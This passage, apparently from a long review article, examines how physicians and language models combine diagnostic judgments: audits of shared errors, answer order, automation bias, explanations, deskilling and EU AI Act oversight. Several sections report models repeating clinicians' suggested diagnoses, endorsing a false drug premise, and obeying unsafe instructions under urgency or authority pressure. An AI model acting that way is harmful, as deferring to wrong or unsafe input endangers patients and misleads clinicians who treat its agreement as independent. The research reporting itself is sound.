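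A hospital running the audit must decide in advance how much overlap in errors it will accept. Amoei and colleagues suggest, for example, rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance, with a stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm. They also require the model to be accurate enough, because a model that is wrong in 30% of cases could pass the overlap test if its errors were independent of the clinician's, but it would catch only 70% of the clinician's errors, compared with 84% in the example.

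The number of cases an audit needs is a bigger practical problem. Shared errors are rare, so a small audit measures them imprecisely. At the error rates in the example, a model whose errors were independent of the clinician's would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts review 20,000 diagnoses, let alone repeat the review after every major update, as the proposal requires.

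The framework is conceptual, and nobody has tested it in practice. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a table for a language model and its own unaided clinicians. But there are good reasons to expect their errors to overlap. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same software. In a million tests of each version, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Radiologists and AI also miss many of the same cancers on mammograms.

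#### The same evidence counted twice

Physicians and models can also mislead each other when they rely on the same evidence. Suppose a physician thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a bacterial infection, and a blood test then multiplies the odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50%. A model is given the same test result, and its answer also points to infection. If the physician treats the model's answer as new evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, they rise to 4:1, or 80%. The physician may then feel sure enough to stop looking for another cause, despite having learned nothing new about the patient from the model.

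Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse this mistake, which they call correlation neglect. In their mathematical model, advice is more useful when the AI knows more that the physician doesn't, but using the advice badly can reduce or outweigh that benefit. If the AI and the physician share little information, even a physician who makes this mistake gains from the advice. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the physician's decisions worse, and only a much stronger one makes them better. An accurate AI can therefore do harm if it mostly repeats what the physician already knows. The theory doesn't establish how much information real physicians and AI models share.

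### Who answers first

Physicians who use a language model usually have to combine its output with their own judgment themselves, and an early trial suggested that they did this poorly. In Goh and colleagues (2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning on a set of written cases. Physicians with conventional resources had a median score of 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One proposed explanation was that the physicians had too little practice in prompting the model.

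*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases to test a more structured approach. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its diagnoses with the physician's, point out disagreements and criticise each possibility. Physicians could then discuss the case with it. The trial included 70 American physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine. Of these, 27 saw the model's analysis before giving their own, while the other 43 answered first and could then revise their answers.

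Physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the model answered after them and 85% when it answered before them. The model alone averaged 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, as could the model's lead over the two groups that used it. The trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points or more between the orders.

The trial had no group that worked without AI throughout. The 75% comes from the answers that the 43 physicians gave before they consulted the model, so some of their later improvement could have come from looking at the case a second time. A second look doesn't explain the 85% in the other group, who answered only after seeing the model's analysis.

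Order mattered more for the final diagnosis and the choice of next steps, which would affect a patient most directly. Physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on these than those who saw it second (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Physicians may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have written down, or they may be more easily persuaded by the model's analysis before they have formed a view, which helps only when the analysis is right.

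Physicians who answered before seeing the model's analysis were still open to influence. Fourteen of the 43 never asked the model anything beyond the required steps, yet all 14 changed some of their answers. On the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 36% of cases after the physician saw the analysis and fell in 8%, usually by one point.

#### Models that repeat the physician

Everett and colleagues also found that the model seemed to copy physicians. After the trial, they checked a random sample of 58 cases, half from each group. The model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

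If a physician types her three suspected diagnoses into the prompt and the model lists all three, she may mistake this for independent confirmation. A paired audit wouldn't detect the problem, because the model isn't given the clinician's opinion during the audit. The model's errors could be nearly independent of physicians' errors in the audit, but overlap heavily with them once physicians start including their suspicions in the prompt.

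Newer models vary widely in how easily a clinician can mislead them. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 61 published hospital cases. They ran some models at several settings for how long they reasoned, for a total of 21 variants. Each variant received the case alone, then with an expert's list of diagnoses that included the right one, and then with an imaginary inexperienced clinician's list that left it out. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis.

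The expert's list raised the share of cases in which a model included the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, partly because models copied the answer from the list. The inexperienced clinician's list lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points. With that list, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, lost 29.8 points, while Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing when it reasoned before answering.

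The misleading input also included next steps that could harm the patient, which experts had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that could be fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11%. On average, models repeated 32% of these potentially fatal steps. Lopez and colleagues found that running a model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs would reduce this average to 5%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered much of the lost accuracy in the three models tested this way.

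A simpler precaution is to have the model analyse the case before it receives the physician's opinion, and to hide the result until the physician has answered. The two opinions are then independent, so agreement between them is some evidence that they are correct. Amoei and colleagues favour having clinicians commit to an answer before they see the model's. But the physicians in the trial made better final decisions when they saw the model's analysis first, so protecting their independence may make those decisions somewhat less accurate. Nobody yet knows whether physicians would revise their answers better if the model's opinion were independent.

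### Reviewing advice afterwards or using it throughout

A physician can also keep the model open while working through a case. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, compared this concurrent approach with a serial one, in which the physician makes a diagnosis before reviewing the model's suggestions. Their system, PULSE, is a medical language model that proposes several diagnoses, searches published research for evidence about them and then revises its answer. They used 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease, all uncommon or very rare.

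PULSE alone diagnosed 57% of cases correctly. One senior specialist scored 66%, while junior specialists averaged 35% and residents 23%. The gap between PULSE and the senior specialist could be due to chance.

Five junior specialists worked serially, and after reviewing the model's suggestions they corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initially wrong diagnoses (the correction rate). Huang and colleagues show the misleading rate, the share of initially right diagnoses changed to wrong ones, only on a graph, and say that physicians rarely made such changes. But their other figures imply a misleading rate of at least 21% for the specialist who did best before using PULSE. This specialist was initially right in 38 of the 82 cases and wrong in 44. Correcting at least 35.4% of those errors means correcting at least 16, which would have brought the total to at least 54 if every right diagnosis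 had been kept. Nobody in the group finished with more than 46 right diagnoses, so this specialist must have abandoned at least eight of the original 38.

All five still improved because they had so many errors to correct. A specialist who starts with 44 errors in 82 cases and corrects 16 of them would have to be misled on 16 of the 38 cases they got right, or 42%, to cancel the gain. If the same specialist saw ordinary patients and was wrong in 10% of cases, a 21% misleading rate would add far more errors than a 35% correction rate would remove.

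None of the five did better than PULSE alone, which was right in 47 cases. Their final diagnoses also followed the model's closely, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 between their successes and its successes. They improved mostly by moving toward the model's answers, which limited them to roughly its accuracy.

Three other junior specialists and three residents used PULSE concurrently. Their accuracy ranged from 45% to 62%, so some of them outperformed both the serial group and PULSE alone. They also agreed with the model less, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.75. Depending on the physician, the physician was right and PULSE wrong in 4% to 17% of the 82 cases, and the reverse was true in 7% to 24%. Concurrent users had no earlier answer to revise, so they have no correction or misleading rate. Because the groups were small and made up of different people, the study can't separate the effect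 of the workflow from differences in skill.

A larger experiment, with simulated primary care patients, also found that advice during the consultation helped. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 65% of 120 consultations without AI and 75% of 140 with it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 12.3 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6), or about one more right diagnosis for every eight consultations.

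### Limiting both kinds of harm

In a longer exchange, a physician might propose two diagnoses, ask the model about a rash, drop one of the diagnoses and ask again. The model can do harm at any of these steps. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, developed a method that limits how often its list of diagnoses fails the physician in either of two ways:

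- The physician's list contains the right diagnosis, but the model's list leaves it out. Noorani and colleagues call this counterfactual harm.
- The physician's final list lacks the right diagnosis, and the model's list lacks it too. They call this a complementarity error.

The hospital sets a target for how often each failure may happen. The model scores every possible diagnosis as 1 minus its estimated probability, so a low score means the disease is likely. A diagnosis goes on the model's list if its score is no higher than a threshold. Diagnoses that the physician has proposed have a separate threshold from the rest, so the hospital can make them harder to exclude.

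After each case, once someone has established the right diagnosis, the method adjusts both thresholds by the same rule:

new threshold = old threshold + *η*(*E* − *ε*)

Here *E* is 1 if that kind of failure occurred and 0 if it didn't, *ε* is the target rate, and *η* sets the size of each adjustment. If the target is 5% and *η* is 0.1, a failure raises the threshold by 0.095, which lets more diagnoses onto the list. A case without a failure lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen such cases cancel one failure, so the threshold stays level only when failures occur in about one case in 20.

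Noorani and colleagues prove that, after *T* cases, the average failure rate is at most *ε* + (1 + *η*)/(*ηT*). In this example, the limit is 16% after 100 cases and 6.1% after 1,000. They assume nothing about how physicians behave or whether the patients change, so the limit would hold even if physicians gradually trusted the model more.

The guarantee covers the model's list, not the physician's decision. The model could also meet strict targets by listing so many diseases that its advice would be useless. A hospital would need to learn the right diagnosis for every patient, which can take months and sometimes never happens.

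In the medical test, one language model, GPT-4o-mini, stood in for the physician, and another, DeepSeek-Chat, gave it advice about invented patients. The study's 50 human participants did a different task, counting shapes in an image that appeared for one second. The AI's list of answers clearly influenced them. With one version of the method, participants who had started with the right answer abandoned it in 35% of trials when the list left it out, and in 5% when it didn't. With another version, those who had started with a wrong answer found the right one in only 36% of trials when the AI listed it, and in 6% when it didn't.

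### The overall picture

Most of these experiments are small, and combining them doesn't yet give a precise answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 that compared clinicians with and without a language model, and found ten. Only two measured diagnostic accuracy or interpretation in a way that could be combined. Together, these suggested that clinicians were 1.59 times as likely to be right with a model, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is wide enough to include both a large harm and a large benefit.

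Two studies that scored diagnosis and management together gave a clearer result, an improvement of 4.9 percentage points (0.65 to 9.1). Wang and colleagues also estimated that a new study might find anything from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Clinicians saved no time on average. Models improved the quality of clinical documents, but about 26% to 36% of the documents contained factual errors. In studies that also tested a model alone, clinicians using the model did not always outperform it.

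*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields and has much more statistical power, though few of the experiments resemble a medical consultation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone. But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (*g* = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Someone who knew in advance which of the two was more accurate would therefore have done better, on average, to rely on that one.

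### The argument for AI alone

In a 2026 JAMA article, Khosla, Emanuel and co-authors argue that AI alone now does better than clinicians who use it, and that the clinicians' involvement makes the results worse. If they are right, requiring a physician to approve every diagnosis adds errors.

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored higher than the physicians who used it. PULSE alone was more accurate than each of the five specialists who reviewed its suggestions. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) describes such results as a challenge to a basic principle of medical informatics about the benefit of combining people and computers.

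Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a similar result in radiology, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. In a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, an AI distinguished normal from abnormal images better than 78% of the radiologists did, yet giving them its results didn't improve their average accuracy. They gave those results too little weight. When the AI's predictions were uncertain, seeing them made the radiologists less accurate.

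*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published by Brodeur and colleagues in Science in April 2026, tested OpenAI's o1-preview partly on real patients' records from an emergency department. Such records are less tidy than a written case with one intended answer. OnPage, a software vendor, gave the main result in the title of its account of the study, *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning*. o1-preview was released in September 2024, and laboratories have since released several more capable generations of models.

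#### Replies

Critics accept that models can outscore physicians in these tests, but they dispute the conclusions drawn from the scores. JMIR, a publisher of digital health research, reports that o1-preview outperformed physicians on some common reasoning tasks, but that the results don't show AI is ready to practise medicine independently. It says researchers need to run trials with new patients.

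One reason for caution is that "AI alone" still depended on clinicians, who had examined the patient, noticed which symptoms mattered and written them down before the model saw anything. Using emergency records addresses the objection that invented cases are too tidy, but staff wrote those records too. Lopez and colleagues cite evidence that members of the public may be no better at identifying their own conditions with a language model's help than without it, even when the model does well on the same cases by itself. A model that reasons better than a physician may therefore still need a physician to collect and select the relevant information.

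The evidence that physicians make models worse is less consistent than the evidence that models score higher. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model's lead over physicians who used it was small enough to be due to chance. In the study by Zöller and colleagues, adding a physician's list made every model more accurate. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* reports that pooled input from clinicians also helped models rank diagnoses in complex cases. Physicians evidently know things the models miss, so much of the loss must come from how physicians use the model's advice.

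PULSE tended to choose rare or elaborate explanations when the evidence supported simpler ones. For example, long immobility can raise a patient's blood calcium because the bones lose it, and PULSE could mistake this for a sign of cancer. Knowing about this tendency might help physicians, because they could check for it specifically, which is easier than reviewing every diagnosis from the beginning.

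*Beyond autonomy* (2026) argues for AI teammates over autonomous AI doctors. It cites a Stanford study in which combining the best individual AI components into one system lowered diagnostic accuracy from 77.4% to 67.7%. This is a good reason to test a complete system before trusting it with patients. But a physician working with a model should be tested as a team for the same reason, since the two may not work well together even if each is good at diagnosis.

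These replies may weaken as models improve. The models that benefited from a physician's list date from 2023 and 2024, and the most accurate of them benefited least. In Amin and colleagues' theory, AI alone eventually does best if models keep improving and people don't get better at using them.

When a physician reviews a model's diagnoses, the error rate falls only if the physician corrects more errors than they introduce. Suppose the model is wrong in 10% of cases and the physician corrects 30% of its errors. The review then lowers the error rate only if the physician changes fewer than 3.3% of the model's correct diagnoses to wrong ones. If a better model is wrong in 3% of cases and the physician still corrects 30% of its errors, the limit falls to 0.9%. A physician who overrules one correct diagnosis in 50 would therefore improve the weaker model's results but worsen those of the better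 one.

Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the cases in which it is confident and clinicians handle the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. This resembles CoDoC, the system that learned when to leave a mammogram to radiologists. Dividing cases this way would be harder in general diagnosis, because a model can be confident in a wrong diagnosis when it hasn't considered the right disease. A hospital would also need many past cases of each kind to learn when the model's confidence is reliable.

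## What happens when the advice is wrong

A physician who reviews a model's diagnosis can improve on it only by noticing when it is wrong. Hospitals and regulators often rely on physicians to catch these errors. Researchers have tested whether clinicians do so by giving them wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

Wrong automated advice was causing errors well before language models. Automation bias first attracted attention in aviation, where pilots with automated aids made less effort to look for other information. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted wrong computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. In another study, wrong alerts in electronic prescribing caused doctors to make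 more errors overall.

### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

Qazi and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 participants were physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

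Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians had access to the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from.

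Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Physicians with unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice, a difference of 18.3 points after adjustment. Consulting the model was optional, but about 70% of physicians in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

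Each wrong recommendation probably lowered diagnostic accuracy about twice as much as these averages suggest, because half of the recommendations in the group given flawed advice were sound. If the sound ones helped both groups equally, the whole difference came from the other three cases, where physicians given flawed advice would have put the right diagnosis first about 37 percentage points less often.

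However, the trial had no group without AI. The comparison group received good advice from a model, so part of the difference between the groups comes from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. Suppose physicians working alone would have been right in 70% of the three cases, and that good advice raised this to 90% and bad advice lowered it to 53%. Of the 37-point difference, 20 points would then come from the benefit of good advice and 17 from the harm of bad advice. Twenty hours of training was not enough to prevent the problem, but the trial can't show whether the training helped, because all the physicians had taken the course.

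Clinicians also miss errors that researchers did not plant. In a pilot at NYU Langone Health, a generative AI tool drafted summaries of 100 hospital stays. Senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI's drafts than in physicians' drafts, but residents edited a smaller share of the AI's drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

### When experience seems to confirm a wrong label

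A physician who follows bad advice might still learn from what happens to the patient. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians, who imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. Each physician saw 60 invented patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them highly sensitive to the drug and 30 less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

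The labels had no bearing on whether the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Physicians nevertheless treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, when the correct rating for both groups was 50.

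The physicians' own choices made the labels look right. At those treatment rates, an average physician would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and about 14 of the 30 others. The difference arose only because fewer patients in the second group got the drug. Treated patients recovered equally often in both groups, but a physician had to compare them to discover that the labels were wrong.

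The second experiment, with 118 different physicians, used a drug that had no effect. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both. An average physician would have seen about 24 treated patients recover, which makes the drug look effective if the physician overlooks the 18 or so untreated patients who also recovered.

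Wrong advice can keep clinicians from learning from experience as well as from correcting the error. A physician who believes a drug won't help a certain group of patients rarely gives it to them, and so seldom sees it work. The hospital's records will also contain few cases of these patients receiving it. If analysts compared recovery rates without accounting for who received the drug, they would find that patients classified as "less sensitive" did worse and conclude that the classification was accurate. A model retrained on those records could learn to repeat the error. Feedback is also slower outside an experiment, and often missing.

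On average, the physicians' ratings followed the labels. No physician could have been certain from 60 patients, because chance alone could make the drug look somewhat better in one group, but chance would have misled physicians in both directions rather than towards the labels. How often they gave the drug did not differ significantly with their general attitude to AI or with how reliable they thought this system was.

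The bias may not be specific to AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public when the labels were not explicitly attributed to an AI, and the new experiments did not include a group that saw labels from a human expert or a group that saw none. The task was also very artificial. Physicians normally know a patient's history, and most are trained to follow tested classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These participants did not know whether anyone had validated the AI, and some might have been more sceptical if it had been described as experimental.

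### Would an explanation help?

One proposed remedy is for the software to explain its advice so that clinicians can spot bad reasoning. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student answered 15 exam questions about which of five drugs to prescribe. For each question, they divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and could then change their answer. Some students saw only the advice, and others also saw an explanation.

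Explanations raised students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when GPT-4o was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the model was wrong. Because GPT-4o was right in about 73% of cases, the net effect was still a gain of 3.3 points. If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would help on average as long as the model was right in more than about 44% of cases.

However, the average doesn't show that explanations did harm when the advice was wrong, which is when a human check was needed. Language models produce equally fluent explanations for right and wrong answers. For example, an explanation that a certain change on an electrocardiogram indicates a heart attack would sound just as convincing if the patient had pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart that can cause the same change. Students also became more certain after reading explanations of wrong advice.

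Explanations of wrong advice most hurt students who knew more and were suitably unsure of themselves, who lost 12.4 points. Less knowledgeable students who were too sure of their answers gained 9.9 points overall. Khanna and colleagues therefore suggest showing explanations only when the AI is very confident, or only to less competent users. The first policy would fail when the AI is very confident but wrong, and the second would require hospitals to assess their doctors' competence.

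Other evidence on explanations is mixed. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points even when it explained its predictions, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. But in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone to 82.7% when it also gave explanations. Thirty-four of them did better with explanations and 20 did worse. Explanations may be more useful when a specialist can check each claim against the image.

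### Experience, and who judges first

Experienced clinicians should find it easier to tell a good argument from a bad one, and a Columbia University study published in August 2026 supports this. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that nearly 800 people used an AI that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. The explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did.

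In an earlier experiment with mammograms, experience gave much less protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had in fact chosen the suggestions. The first 10 were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists classified these shares of the mammograms correctly:

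| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Many differences between the two studies could explain the conflict, including the task and how the AI presented its advice. The 10 correct suggestions at the start may also have affected the results. AHRQ warns that people monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones, and that clinicians may become less vigilant when a model rarely errs. If so, physicians who resist bad advice in a short experiment may do worse after a year of using a model that is nearly always right.

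Asking clinicians to record their own judgement first might preserve some independence. In the Columbia study, people deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming a view, and physicians deferred especially strongly when its explanation came first. This is consistent with the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians made better final decisions when they saw GPT-4's analysis first, because the model there was usually right and deferring to it helped.

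Judging before seeing the advice isn't enough protection, though. All the students in Khanna's study recorded their beliefs first, and explanations of wrong advice still harmed their performance. A hospital still needs the recorded answers to calculate the correction and misleading rates.

### Confidence displays and forced reflection

Software can also show how likely each answer is to be right. In the experiment with medical students, some saw one recommendation and others saw the model's top two with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. Explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy by 6.6 points when students saw probabilities, compared with 3.1 points when they saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues suggest that persuasive explanations made students falsely certain despite the uncertainty shown.

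A different display did better in a second randomised trial by the group that had tested physicians in Pakistan. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

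One likely reason for the better result is that other models supplied the rating. A model's own probability depends on the same reasoning as its answer, while a second model may detect an error that the first one missed. But this was probably easier in the trial because the researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's answers, so the other models were not especially likely to share them. Zöller and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistake on difficult real cases, so the light could be green for a wrong diagnosis. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

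Forced reflection has weaker support. It makes clinicians consider alternatives before they settle on a diagnosis. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2014 trial in which teaching medical students to reflect this way did not reduce diagnostic errors. That trial concerned the students' own biases, and reflection might work better when software prompts it at the moment of disagreement. But clinicians can answer a compulsory question without thinking, as some did when they clicked through the examination questions in ePOCT+.

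Of these remedies, the independent rating has the most direct evidence, from one trial of 72 physicians who were still working from invented cases.

### Unsafe instructions from clinicians

To catch a clinician's errors, a model has to point them out, and being able to produce the right answer doesn't guarantee that it will. In Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*, researchers first confirmed that five models from OpenAI and Meta could always match a brand-name drug with its generic name. They then asked the models to write a note telling people that Tylenol had new side effects and that they should take acetaminophen instead, though the two are the same drug. Amoei and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models endorse unsafe premises instead of correcting them.

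Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested the problem on a much larger scale in 2026. According to Market Business News, they gave 20 open-weight models 601 cases, of which 501 were variants of 50 invented scenarios and 100 came from a database of hospital records. Each case included an instruction that could conflict with the patient's safety, such as one to skip recommended follow-up blood tests to reduce workload. Some versions of the instruction stressed urgency or invoked a supervisor's authority, according to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices*. Each model chose among four actions, including obeying the instruction, keeping to the recommended monitoring and asking a clinician for help.

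Models made a potentially harmful choice in 16.6% of responses. Adding a brief safety reminder to verify the request or refer it to someone else lowered the share to 10.1%, with reductions in 19 of the 20 models. A hospital could easily add such a reminder to a model's standing instructions.

Pressure from the user seems to account for much of the harm. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* reports, citing what appears to be the same project, that prompts with social pressure raised harmful choices from 9.6% to 16%. This matters in hospitals, where an unsafe instruction may well come from a senior doctor in a hurry.

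A 10.1% failure rate is still high for a safety check, although it doesn't mean that one in ten real requests would end in harm. The researchers wrote the unsafe instructions themselves, limited the answers to four options and did not try to estimate risk in practice. They also ran each combination 10 times. In 80.4% of these sets, the model gave the same kind of answer every time, but in some of the others it switched between safe and harmful choices. A hospital that tests a model once and gets a safe answer could therefore get a harmful one later.

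An error can also reach a model through the patient's record, without any instruction. In another study of language models, researchers inserted false recommendations into hospital discharge notes. Eyal Klang, who helped lead the study, says in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that current systems can treat confident medical language as true by default. A confident tone from either the clinician or the model can therefore mislead the other.

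### Skill after months of assistance

The clinicians in the experiments described so far were able to judge the advice, even if they didn't do so. Relying on software for months could reduce that ability. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four centres in Poland.

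During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The centres in the study began using such software at the end of 2021, and the date of the examination then determined whether the doctor had AI. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI at the same centres in the three months afterwards. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

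If the fall was real, about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that doctors would have found three months earlier. But the study had no comparison centres that never used AI, so a change in patients, staffing or workload at the time could have contributed. Chance could also account for some of the fall. The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the patients could have differed in other ways.

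Even a real fall wouldn't necessarily mean the doctors had lost skill. They may have become used to the software's marks and searched less actively when it was off. A reminder or a few days' practice might fix a lapse in attention, whereas lost skill could take much longer to rebuild. Following the same doctors for longer, with regular periods without AI, would help researchers tell the two apart. They would also need comparison centres that had not yet started using AI.

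The harm depends on how often doctors work without AI. If it is always available, patients might still benefit overall, because its extra detections could outweigh the decline in unaided detection. The decline matters when the system fails, when a doctor moves to a hospital that doesn't have it, or when the AI misses an adenoma and the doctor is the only other check. Young doctors who train with AI may never learn to detect adenomas without it. Clinicians can also learn from AI, as some in Nairobi seem to have done from a language model's alerts.

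### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, including AI in medical devices that need assessment by an outside body before sale. Under Article 14, manufacturers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also specifically requires that the design enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires hospitals using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

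Vinas and colleagues say that the Act bars AI from operating autonomously in healthcare and that people are expected to validate or reject its output. Article 14 is less strict. It requires oversight in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy, but does not require a clinician to approve every result.

The duty was due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). A general-purpose chatbot that a doctor consults on their own initiative will probably fall outside the duty if its maker doesn't intend it for medical use, although it can mislead physicians just as easily.

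Manufacturers can meet much of Article 14 through design, by stating a system's known weaknesses, showing how certain its advice is and providing a button to reject it. But the physicians in Pakistan had learned about the dangers of AI and could ignore the model, and they still did much worse when its advice was wrong. The physicians who followed meaningless labels could have overruled them at each of 60 decisions. A system may satisfy the wording of the law if its users are aware of automation bias and can override its advice, but they may still miss its errors.

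Transparency has the same limitation. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Khanna and colleagues read this as a mandate for explanations, but the text doesn't clearly require an explanation of every recommendation, and their results are a good reason not to read it that way. The researchers propose that regulators require randomised trials of a system's effect on decisions instead of prescribing a particular form of transparency.

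Before a hospital relies on its clinicians to supervise an algorithm, it could test them with practice cases that include some deliberately wrong advice, count how many errors they catch, and repeat the test every year to detect any loss of skill. If they caught only half, the hospital would need another safeguard, such as an independent second model or a colleague who hadn't seen the advice.

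## A language model that checks consultations in Nairobi

Most of the language model experiments described so far used written or invented cases. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has used a language model during consultations with real patients since February 2024. Most of these patients see clinical officers, who study for three years, spend another year as supervised interns, and then treat everyone from newborns to elderly people. Clinical officers may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask, according to KIOS's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a 2026 public radio report.

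Penda's program, AI Consult, comments on an officer's notes. Penda has rebuilt it more than once, because officers benefit only from advice that reaches them in time and that they take seriously.

### From decision trees to a button

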